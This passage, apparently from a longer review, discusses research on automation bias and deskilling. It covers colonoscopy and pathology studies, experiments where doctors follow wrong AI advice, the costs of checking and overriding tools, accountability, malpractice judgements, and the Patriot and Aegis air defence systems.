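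The rate fell most, by about 12 points, at the centre where it had started highest, at 39.7%. The researchers acknowledge that an unusually high rate tends to move back towards the average anyway. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after, but they are too rare for this to be very reassuring.

"Deskilling" may also be the wrong word. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when the AI was on. If doctors kept that habit on days without AI, the problem would be more like the missed gauges in the flight simulators than the loss of skill Bainbridge described, and might disappear much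 faster.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose the term "skill reallocation" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study of the same title. When a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and attend to others, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors, replying to this and other letters, described their study as hypothesis-generating and said that trials should establish whether the effect is real.

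### Studies that found no decline

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Seven of the doctors were relatively inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. The outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that does not require laboratory confirmation.

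| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases, so the trial found no lasting gain or loss of skill, but a moderate loss is possible. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The AI had not improved these doctors' detection, so they may not have come to depend on it. Among the inexperienced doctors, ordinary learning over the roughly 17 months between the first and last phases could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

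Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were using AI on some days and not on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Detection without AI might therefore fall while doctors still use it on other days, then recover once they stop.

A Japanese study complicates this explanation. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed doctors at one hospital from 2021 to 2023, with AI installed in half of the examination rooms. As in Poland, doctors worked both with and without AI during this time, but their detection rate without it did not decline. Those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI was installed improved even when working without it, while the others showed no significant change. The researchers analysed 4,712 patients, matched so that those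 examined with and without AI were similar. Pedersen and colleagues object that three years is long enough for ordinary improvement to hide a loss of skill. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but notes that it comes from a single centre and that developers of the AI system were among the researchers.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, reports that doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without AI, with more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that the software's markers draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. That would be an omission error caused by the software's correct detections as well as its misses. But the hospital did not assign patients to rooms at random, and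 an invasive cancer is usually harder to overlook than a small polyp, so a difference between the patients seems at least as likely an explanation as distraction.

Sánchez classes the Polish result as a "signal", a label for findings from a single study or from a design that leaves other explanations open. That label is fair, although Sánchez's search found no other direct study of deskilling, missing the Norwegian and Japanese ones. Together, the three studies make a temporary dip in unaided performance plausible but do not establish a lasting loss of skill among experienced endoscopists. None of them tested Bainbridge's warning about later generations. The Polish doctors had learned their skills long before AI arrived, the Norwegian trial required at least 100 previous colonoscopies, and the Japanese study excluded examinations by novices.

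### Keeping the ability to work without the machine

Hospital leaders disagree about how much a loss of skill would matter. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports a discussion among several of them at a New York conference. Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health in North Carolina, said that clinicians there already feel uncomfortable when the AI is unavailable, and asked which skills they need to retain. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, recalled worrying that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, surgeons can treat many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

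Chehade's example shows that a profession can sometimes lose a skill without harm, because better technology took over the emergency as well as the routine operation. Bainbridge's problem arises where a person still has to step in. If the software misses a polyp, only the doctor can find it during that examination.

Dyrda (2026), in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*, reports that Banner Health, a US hospital system, reviews every AI tool before trainees can use it. Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, describes hospitals adding safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate audits of how well doctors perform with and without it. Separate audits matter because combined results can hide a decline in doctors' skills. If doctors found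 fewer adenomas on their own but the software made up the difference, the combined results would not change until the software failed.

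## How a recommendation changes a person's judgement

A machine can also lead people into commission errors by recommending the wrong action. In 1992, Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues gave pilots in a simulator an engine fire and an automated checklist that wrongly recommended shutting down the other engine. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx report in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) that 75% of the pilots did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. With a traditional checklist, 25% shut down the wrong engine.

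A wrong recommendation can mislead someone in four ways, and a single bad decision can involve all of them. For example, an emergency doctor might see a patient with chest pain and, on her own, put the chance of a heart attack at 20%. The software's estimate is 2%, and she settles on 6% because she starts from that number and adjusts too little, which is called anchoring. She then stops searching early and skips a second blood test. The heart trace looks slightly odd, but she discounts it as normal variation. Finally, she sends the patient home and never hears that another hospital admitted him the next day, so she assumes the software was right and trusts it a little more next time.

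### Anchoring on the suggestion

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first number or answer one sees. In a 1974 demonstration by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65, even though the number was irrelevant to the question. A diagnostic tool's suggestion is usually informative, so anchoring on it means giving it more weight than its accuracy warrants.

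Rosbach and colleagues measured this pull among their 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. Laboratories use such estimates to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour for a DNA test, and an overestimate can lead to a falsely reassuring result.

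The experts' final estimates were close to an even blend of their own earlier estimate (weight 0.55) and the AI's (0.44). The AI's errors were real, not planted. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and often wrong on the rest. The experts gave its estimate less weight when it was worse than their own, but they still gave it some. They also felt surer of their answers with the AI than without it, and they relied on it more where they felt surer.

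Their average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12, so the AI helped overall. But it did more harm than good to judgements about whether a sample had at least 25% tumour cells, the share that one type of DNA sequencing requires. In 560 judgements, experts followed the AI from a correct answer on this threshold to an incorrect one 38 times, which is the 7% rate of negative consultations, and from an incorrect answer to a correct one 29 times. Average error can fall even as more of these answers become wrong, because a small shift in an estimate can change the answer only near the threshold. An expert who moves from 70% to 60% when the truth is 55% has removed most of a large error without changing any decision. One who moves from 27% to 23% when the truth is 28% has rejected a usable sample.

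Some of the 38 reversals might have happened without the AI. Experts disagree widely when they estimate tumour cells by eye, and someone who returns to an image after two weeks will sometimes reach a different judgement unaided. Rosbach and colleagues had no group that judged the images twice without the AI, so they could not tell how many reversals would have happened anyway. The weight of 0.44 may also be too high as a measure of the AI's influence. An accurate AI and an expert taking a fresh look will both tend towards the truth, so their estimates will tend to converge even if the AI has no influence.

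### Failing to look, or looking and discounting

In Skitka's experiment with 80 students, those given an automated aid followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although they could easily have checked them against gauges and a map that they knew were reliable. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

These figures do not show whether the students looked at the gauges. They may have pressed the button as soon as the instruction appeared, which Skitka calls a "short-circuited analysis", or they may have seen the gauge and believed the aid instead. She designed three more studies to distinguish between these possibilities, with written scenarios set in an aircraft, a car and a nuclear power plant. The scenarios made the computer's message and the other readings equally prominent, so participants had nothing to search for. Anyone who still sided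 with the computer had presumably seen the contrary evidence and discounted it. Skitka also examined whether people simply prefer acting to doing nothing, which would make them follow any instruction to act.

People's beliefs about computers seem to matter most when the evidence is easy to find. Jovchevski and colleagues report that when Skitka and her co-authors made all the relevant data easily accessible, a belief in computers' superior judgement strongly predicted whether people followed a recommendation that the data contradicted. When people had to work to find the information, that belief mattered much less than their attention and effort.

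Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish between weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the machine without consulting readily available evidence. In the strong form, the person knows about the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. They regard the weak form as close to negligence, because the operator has skipped checks that the job requires. The strong form troubles them more, because the operator has checked the evidence but still lets the machine make a judgement that was the operator's to make.

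Jovchevski and colleagues' military example is the US Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the 2003 Iraq War, killing three aircrew. Investigators found that the operators had acted on the system's classification of the aircraft as threats despite noticing that some of its displays were wrong. This looks like strong automation bias, but the operators may have had very little time, and the researchers also argue that an error is not automation bias if the operator had no reasonable chance to check. Noticing that some displays were wrong also did not give the operators good evidence that the aircraft were friendly.

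### A mental shortcut or too much trust

Researchers disagree about why people defer to machines. According to the cognitive-heuristic account, which Mosier and Skitka developed, people save mental effort wherever they can, so they accept the machine's answer instead of checking, even if they don't think the machine is especially clever. According to the overtrust account, which Parasuraman and Manzey support in their 2010 review, people follow a machine because its reputation or their own good experience with it leads them to believe it is more reliable than it is.

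The two accounts suggest different remedies. If people follow the machine to save effort, they should catch more errors when checking becomes easier, whatever they think of the machine. If they follow it because they trust it too much, easier checking will do little until they trust it less.

Skitka's students underestimated the accuracy of the aid's instructions, as well as its announcements, so overtrust is a poor explanation for their commission errors too. The heuristic account does not easily explain why people who had all the data in front of them still sided with the computer, since checking would have taken almost no effort. The data-labelling experiment in the *International AI Safety Report* supports both accounts, since the effort of correcting the AI and people's attitudes to it both mattered.

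The evidence fits best if effort explains most of the failures to look, and trust explains more of the cases in which people look and then discount what they see. Both failures can occur when someone has only one task. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias among people doing a single task, such as reading heart traces or looking for cancer on a scan. The missed alarms in flight simulators, by contrast, were common only when people had other work to do.

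### Experiments with wrong advice

The best-known medical experiment on commission errors is *Automation Bias in Mammography*, which Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale and showed them suggested ratings, supposedly from an AI. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images, then wrong for 12 of the next 40. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the rate fell from 82% to about 46%.

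These falls overstate the harm from wrong advice. The radiologists saw a suggestion with every image, so the experiment compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice. Part of the gap comes from losing the help of a correct suggestion, and the radiologists would have made some of the errors on their own. Sánchez applies the label "signal" both to evidence from simulated reading tests like this one and to the Polish colonoscopy result.

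Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, compared the diagnoses doctors made with and without seeing an AI's suggestions, which the mammography experiment did not do. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced possible diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only some. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of cases if they could see it and in 38.8% if they could not.

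Doctors often made the same mistake when the AI's suggestion was hidden, so the AI does not account for the whole 55.8%. This was probably because the cases were deliberately difficult and misled doctors and software alike. Seeing the suggestion may have added about 17 percentage points. With so few doctors and cases, that difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.09), so the results are compatible with either no effect or a large one.

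A language model's errors can mislead doctors even when they know how such models fail. Qazi and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a study of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and could also consult conventional sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Three other doctors, who did not know which group each answer came from, scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

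The physicians who received only sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. The second group's average covers all six cases, but only three contained errors. If this group did as well as the other on the three sound cases, it must have averaged about 62% on the flawed ones, a drop of 23 percentage points. Like the mammography experiment, the trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show how far the physicians fell below their unaided level. It also had no untrained group, so the training may have helped without being enough.

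In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) recorded people's answers before and after they saw the AI's. The 54 radiography students and 40 qualified radiographers each judged three X-ray examinations of arms or hands, drawn at random from a set of 21. Participants first decided whether an image showed an abnormality. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and finally its yes-or-no verdict and percentage confidence. The AI had done well on its original test images but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations, and it gave one of its wrong verdicts with 99.3% confidence.

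| Change in accuracy after all the AI's feedback | Students | Radiographers |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | +13.0 points | +14.7 points |
| When the AI was wrong | −9.6 points | −4.3 points |
| All examinations | +4.4 points | +7.5 points |

The AI therefore improved accuracy overall despite being little better than chance. Some of the gain may have come from participants viewing all the images of an examination again before seeing the AI's result. The apparent advantage of experience is also uncertain because radiographers made only 39 final decisions in cases where the AI was wrong, so a fall of 4.3 percentage points amounts to fewer than two decisions. Participants used their own devices, and over 40% of them viewed the X-rays on a phone.

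In examinations with a real abnormality, seeing the heatmap alone lowered participants' accuracy from about 66% to 58%. Accuracy then rose to 72% once they had the verdict. Participants may have stopped searching outside the highlighted areas after seeing the heatmap, although Rainey and colleagues suggest instead that such maps are too coarse and may confuse people. Average trust in AI fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale over the course of the study. The participants seem to have noticed that the AI was unreliable, but its wrong answers still lowered their accuracy.

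### How following a label hides the mistake

In all of these experiments, people made decisions without finding out whether they had been right. Feedback should help, since a doctor who sees what happens to patients could learn that a tool is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with physicians recruited online. In the first of two experiments, 105 physicians each saw 60 patients with a fictitious disease, one at a time, and chose whether to treat each one with a new drug. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to the drug and the other half less sensitive. After each decision, the physician immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

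The labels were meaningless, since in each group 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it. The correct score for the drug's effectiveness was therefore 50 out of 100 in both groups, the difference between the two rates. But the physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At the end, they scored its effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second.

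In the second experiment, 118 other physicians did the same task with an ineffective drug; 70% of patients recovered with or without it. These physicians also treated more of the patients labelled highly sensitive, and they judged the drug moderately effective, especially in that group. The table shows what an average physician would have seen in each group of 30 patients, given how many they treated and the recovery rates the researchers programmed.

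| | Working drug, "highly sensitive" | Working drug, "less sensitive" | Useless drug, "highly sensitive" | Useless drug, "less sensitive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 26.8 | 16.7 | 23.5 | 11.0 |
| Recovered after treatment | 18.8 | 11.7 | 16.4 | 7.7 |
| Not treated | 3.2 | 13.3 | 6.5 | 19.0 |
| Recovered without treatment | 0.6 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 13.3 |
| Physicians' effectiveness score | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
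| Correct score | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

With the working drug, physicians who followed the label produced evidence that seemed to support it. About 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recovered, compared with 14 of the others, but only because more of the first group had received the drug. A physician who compared the two totals would have concluded that the AI was right. Following the label also led to about five fewer recoveries per physician, because the drug would have helped the untreated patients just as much.

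To discover the mistake, a physician had to compare treated with untreated patients inside each group. Physicians who followed the label left only about three patients untreated in the "highly sensitive" group, which made the comparison difficult. There is a 51% chance that none of three such patients will recover, which would make the drug look more effective than it was. A physician who treated all 30 would have had no untreated patients to compare them with.

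Missing evidence is only part of the explanation, as the useless drug shows. Among the patients labelled less sensitive, an average physician left 19 untreated and saw 13 of them recover, the same rate as with treatment. That was ample evidence that the drug did nothing, but the physicians still scored it at 47. The total number of recoveries could not have misled them, because it was about 21 in both groups. But about twice as many patients in the "highly sensitive" group received the drug and then recovered. In both experiments, the group with more of these recoveries received the higher score. This matches earlier research on causal illusions, in which people overrate a treatment because they often see it followed by recovery and neglect the people who recovered without it.

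People are prone to that illusion without any AI, so only the gap of about 20 points between the two groups can be attributed to the labels. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that the difference in treatment caused the gap. Some physicians may have paid little attention to the outcomes and repeated the label. To find out, an experimenter would have to fix which patients received the drug and see whether the scores still differed.

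The first experiment also counts against the disputed view that people follow AI recommendations simply because they trust the AI too much. Afterwards, the physicians rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, but those who rated it higher had not followed the labels more closely. Their general attitudes to AI made no clear difference either. However, the study could easily have missed a weak relationship.

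Vinas and colleagues also consider the more charitable reading that it was reasonable for the physicians to follow the label for the first few patients. The disease and the drug were invented, so the physicians had no medical knowledge to check the labels against, and nobody told them whether the AI had been properly tested. Doctors also learn to work within established classifications unless they have good reason to depart from them. This does not excuse the physicians' effectiveness scores, which they gave after seeing whether each of 60 patients recovered.

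Similar feedback can arise wherever a tool's ranking determines which outcomes people see. If social workers visit only the families that a tool scores as high-risk, they will find some serious problems but rarely learn what they would have found in the other homes. The tool will seem accurate even if its scores are no better than chance. They could test it by also visiting a random sample of low-scored families, but those visits would take time that an agency may feel it cannot spare.

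### From simulated cases to real clinics

In all of these medical experiments, the participants knew that no patient would suffer if they were wrong. Many also lacked information they would have at work, such as a patient's history or a colleague's opinion. These conditions could make people rely on a tool more than they would in practice. However, a long run of correct answers from a real tool could make people rely on it more at work than they did in the experiments.

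Planted errors can also produce more negative consultations than the same number of natural errors. An experimenter can attach a wrong answer to an easy case, which the doctor would have got right alone. A real tool is more likely to fail on difficult cases, where the doctor may also be wrong and so have no correct judgement to give up. The pathology and radiography studies avoided this problem by using AI systems that made their own mistakes. These studies found smaller effects than the mammography experiment, but the tasks and measures differ too much for a direct comparison.

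Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, tried to explain why studies of automation bias disagree. By their count, nine of the studies they reviewed found the bias and four did not. Most of the nine used paid online workers or gave experts a task outside their job. The few that tested experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias, and all four studies that found no bias also tested experts on realistic tasks. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that people who gain nothing from answering carefully may accept the AI's answer to finish sooner.

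That is plausible, but the survey counted studies without comparing their effect sizes, and studies of experts tend to be small, which makes a real bias easier to miss. Familiarity with the work does not fully protect against bias either. Radiologists routinely read mammograms and pathologists routinely estimate tumour cells, yet both groups gave up correct answers or scored far worse when the advice was wrong. In both experiments the more experienced specialists relied on the AI less, so they may also have benefited less when it was right.

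Evidence from real clinics is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 specialists and 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. Some patients answered a chatbot's questions about their symptoms. The chatbot then wrote a report with up to three possible diagnoses and suggested tests, which the specialist read before the consultation. To find out whether specialists simply adopted the report's suggestions, the researchers trained a computer model on 876 sets of clinical notes to tell whether a specialist had received a report. The model did no better than chance. There was also no detectable difference in the numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments between notes written with a report and those written without one.

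This result is reassuring about wholesale copying, although the researchers had made copying difficult by having the specialists read the report on the patient's phone, to stop them from pasting it into their notes. It is much weaker evidence about commission errors, because a note with one wrong diagnosis adopted from the chatbot looks like any other, and Tao and colleagues did not separately analyse the cases in which the chatbot was wrong. When they compared reports with notes, the diagnoses agreed in 67% of cases and conflicted in only a few per cent. In the rest, the specialist had written nothing to compare. This agreement could mean that the chatbot was usually right, that the specialists followed it, or both.

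The chatbot's reports shortened the specialists' consultations by 29%, from 4.4 minutes to 3.1, and most of the specialists who found the chatbot useful named its suggested diagnoses as one of its most valuable features. They may have saved time because the patient's history was already on the screen, or because they asked fewer questions once they had a plausible answer. To find out which, researchers would need to check whether the specialists noticed when the chatbot was wrong.

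## How workload, rules and liability affect reliance

A worker who doubts a tool may still follow it because the job does not always leave time to check. A worker can decide sensibly which outputs to check and still let many errors through.

### What a check is worth

A simple formula gives the value of checking one output:

value of a check = chance that the output is wrong × chance that the check catches the error × harm avoided

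Expressing harm in minutes makes it possible to compare this value with the time a check takes. Suppose a hospital pharmacist uses software that proposes drug doses. The software gets 2% of doses wrong, a check catches 70% of these errors, and preventing one error is worth 500 minutes of staff time. A check is then worth 0.02 × 0.7 × 500 = 7 minutes, so the pharmacist should do it if it takes 5 minutes.

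If the developer halves the error rate to 1%, a check is worth only 3.5 minutes, so the pharmacist has reason to stop checking. (The break-even error rate is about 1.4%.) On these figures stopping is efficient, because the average combined burden of checking time and harm falls from 8 minutes per dose to 5. But the share of doses that are wrong rises from 0.6% with checks to 1% without them, even though the tool has improved. Patients may still gain if the pharmacist spends the saved time on something more useful.

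The pharmacist also does not suffer the harm personally. A pharmacist who gave that harm a tenth of its true weight would value a check at 0.7 minutes even with the worse tool, and so would never do one. Most health workers care about their patients far more than that, but many decisions about checking affect strangers they will never see again.

The formula also assumes that errors are spread evenly. Suppose the improved software gets 0.2% of doses wrong for nine-tenths of patients and 8.2% wrong for the rest, who are mostly small children. The average is still 1%, but a check is worth 0.7 minutes for the first group and almost 29 minutes for the second. A pharmacist who goes by the average will stop doing the most valuable checks. The software may not help identify those patients. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that a system can continue to make confident predictions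 when it meets a case unlike its training data.

Errors can cluster in time too. After the Royal Majesty's antenna cable came loose, the ship's GPS receiver gave only estimated positions for the rest of the voyage, so one careful comparison with Loran-C could have exposed all the errors. Regular checks also reveal when a tool has got worse. If everyone stops checking a tool when its error rate is 1%, nobody may notice a rise to 3%.

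### Time pressure, staffing and difficult cases

Suppose the pharmacist handles 60 doses in a shift. Checking them all would take five hours, but the rest of the job leaves only two, which is enough for 24 checks. If the pharmacist picks those doses at random, the checks will catch 28% of the software's errors, compared with 70% if every dose were checked. To catch more, the pharmacist needs more time, a quicker check or a better way of choosing which doses to examine, because trying harder will not help much.

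Research broadly, though not consistently, suggests that a heavy workload makes people miss more errors. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are less likely to catch a decision support tool's errors at the end of a shift or when they have several tasks at once, as in the flight simulators. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, linked automation bias to the mental effort a decision demands. When they found the bias in single tasks, those tasks were typically diagnoses that were complicated to verify. However, few of the studies they reviewed reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control group.

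*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which neither harder prescribing tasks nor interruptions changed how often the software's mistakes led people into error. This may be because harder cases do not always take longer to check. Looking up whether two drugs interact takes about as long for a patient with ten conditions as for a patient with one. Interruptions in a simulation also do not keep real patients waiting, so the experiment may have missed much of what makes interruptions harmful at work.

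### When overriding costs more than accepting

A worker who finds a probable error still has to act on it. Many systems let people accept a recommendation with one click but require a written reason or a supervisor's approval to reject it. Fear of blame can discourage workers from rejecting recommendations more than the paperwork does.

Suppose a nurse thinks there is a 60% chance that a recommendation is wrong, and that a mistake in either direction would hurt the patient equally. The nurse should override it. But suppose managers blame staff twice as much for a mistaken override as for following bad advice. If the blame for following bad advice counts as 1, the expected blame is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for overriding and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for accepting. A nurse who wants to avoid blame will follow the recommendation even though it is probably wrong, and will override only when at least two-thirds sure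 that it is wrong. If managers blame mistaken overrides four times as much as following bad advice, the nurse needs to be 80% sure.

Sometimes workers cannot override an AI system at all. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) opens with Susan, a nurse arriving for a night shift she had asked not to work. An AI system decides how many nurses each shift needs and who they will be, and she has looked all week without finding anyone on the staff who can override it. Susan is a fictional composite of real nurses' experiences, so her story cannot show how common the problem is. The report's publisher, the AI Now Institute, is a prominent critic of the AI industry, and Wells and Park argue that hospitals are adopting these tools hastily and almost covertly.

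Susan accepted the schedule without believing it was right, so her case is not automation bias. A hospital that counted accepted schedules would still record her as complying with the software. High acceptance rates are therefore weak evidence of trust unless staff have a practical way to refuse. A scheduling system can also affect how nurses use every other tool on the ward, because the number of nurses on a shift determines how much time each has to check the tools' output.

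### Making people answer for their decisions

An employer can try to make workers check more by telling them they will have to justify their decisions. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) described tests of this idea with students and professional pilots.

In the experiment with pilots, which Mosier and colleagues published in full in 1998, the researchers told some pilots that they would evaluate how the pilots used a simulator's automated systems and interview them about it afterwards. They told the others that a computer fault had stopped them from recording performance, and they pointed the video camera away. This difference in accountability had no significant effect. But pilots in either group who said afterwards that they had felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors.

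The student experiment, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, had a clearer result. Students held accountable for accuracy or overall performance checked more and made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not. They took no longer to respond, so checking must have been quick. The result may not apply to work where a check takes five minutes.

Professional pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so an interview with a researcher may have made them feel little more accountable. The link between feeling accountable and checking is only a correlation, and conscientious pilots may simply feel more accountable and check more. Interviews are also a flawed way to hold people to account, because when the pilots described their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues that they had expected to see but that had not been there.

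Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies of accountability in people supervising automation. In earlier accountability research, the experimenter was present as an authority figure, and nobody knew how long the effects lasted. Wilkins had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner and told half of them to expect an interview. The two groups differed in their scores and in how much they shared with the partner, but the game did not test whether they caught a machine's mistakes.

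Telling people that they are responsible may have little effect on its own. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on choosing job applicants with an AI system, participants who were told they were responsible clicked on one set of detailed pages an average of 14.5 times, compared with 12.5 in the control group. Individuals varied so much that this difference means little. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that decision support software may itself weaken a user's sense of moral responsibility. If it does, an employer who reminds staff of their responsibility may only offset this effect.

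### How people judge doctors who follow or reject AI

Legal scholars have worried that malpractice law discourages doctors from following AI advice, because courts tend to favour standard treatment. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) tested how people would judge such cases. They analysed responses from 1,202 US adults standing in for jurors, 248 German physicians standing in for court-appointed medical experts, and 1,358 German adults included for comparison.

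Each participant read one version of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital's AI system recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy, and her doctor either accepted the recommendation or rejected it and gave the other dose. In every version, the doctor's decision harmed her. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

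The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received, so each row compares doctors who gave the same treatment and got the same result.

| Participants and dose given | The AI had recommended this dose | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| US adults, non-standard dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians, standard dose | 6.03 | 5.79 |
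| German physicians, non-standard dose | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults, standard dose | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| German adults, non-standard dose | 4.80 | 4.73 |

In every row, participants judged the doctor more favourably when the AI had recommended the dose. The difference was statistically significant in four of the six rows, but not for German physicians rating the standard dose or German adults rating the non-standard one. Since every patient came to harm, doctors who followed the AI had in effect over-relied on it, while those who rejected it had probably under-relied. Participants were somewhat more forgiving of over-reliance, and that imbalance could lead a nurse to follow doubtful advice.

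The imbalance depended on what the AI recommended. When it recommended the standard dose, all three groups rated a doctor who accepted it significantly higher than one who rejected it. When it recommended the non-standard dose, the ratings for accepting and rejecting it were statistically equivalent. On this evidence, a doctor who suspects that an unusual recommendation is wrong risks little by giving standard treatment instead. A doctor who departs from both the AI and standard care, perhaps because of something unusual about the patient, is at greater risk.

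These effects were all smaller than one point on a seven-point scale, and every average was above the midpoint. The participants judged a single written story, without lawyers or deliberation, and Tacconelli and colleagues excluded nearly half of the US sample for incomplete surveys or failed attention checks. The study measured how people judge doctors, which may differ from how doctors expect to be judged or how they act on that expectation.

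### Patriot and Aegis

An organisation's rules can also affect how much its staff rely on a tool. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares two American air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both can identify a threat and fire at it without human input, but they also have modes in which a person makes those decisions.

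The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. In that mode the system fires unless a person stops it, so accepting its decision requires no action. The Army chose this default because an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. But critics found that the Army's training emphasised rote drills over judgement, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had given crews confidence in it. In some of the friendly fire incidents of 2003, the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a person approved the attack on a misidentified target. Requiring human approval did not prevent these attacks because the crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system.

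The Navy gave people a larger role. Several sailors work on identifying an aircraft even when Aegis could do so itself, and a 1991 training manual warned that its equipment for telling friend from foe might malfunction. But in 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels and had received warnings of an attack, reported a descending military one.

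Kahn and colleagues present the Vincennes shootdown as a case of bias against automation, but the crew may equally have misread a display under extreme stress and believed they were reporting what Aegis showed. The manual appeared three years later, so it is not evidence of what that crew had learned. A few disasters are also not enough to establish which service's policy is safer, because the systems face different threats and nobody has counted the errors each policy prevented. The comparison does show that two organisations can give people very different roles with similar technology, and that a person kept in charge will not necessarily use the machine's correct output.

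### Arrests after face recognition matches

Police face recognition software compares a picture of a suspect with a database of photographs and returns the people who look most similar. As of June 10, 2026, US police were known to have wrongfully arrested 15 people because of a false match, according to *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against police use of the technology. That count is already too low because it included no cases from Kentucky, where Alain Vizcay Osorio is now suing over his arrest in 2024.

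The true number is probably higher, since a case becomes known only if someone discovers the mistake and makes it public. The count also can't be used to estimate how often police make such mistakes, because there are no matching figures for the searches they ran or the guilty people they found.

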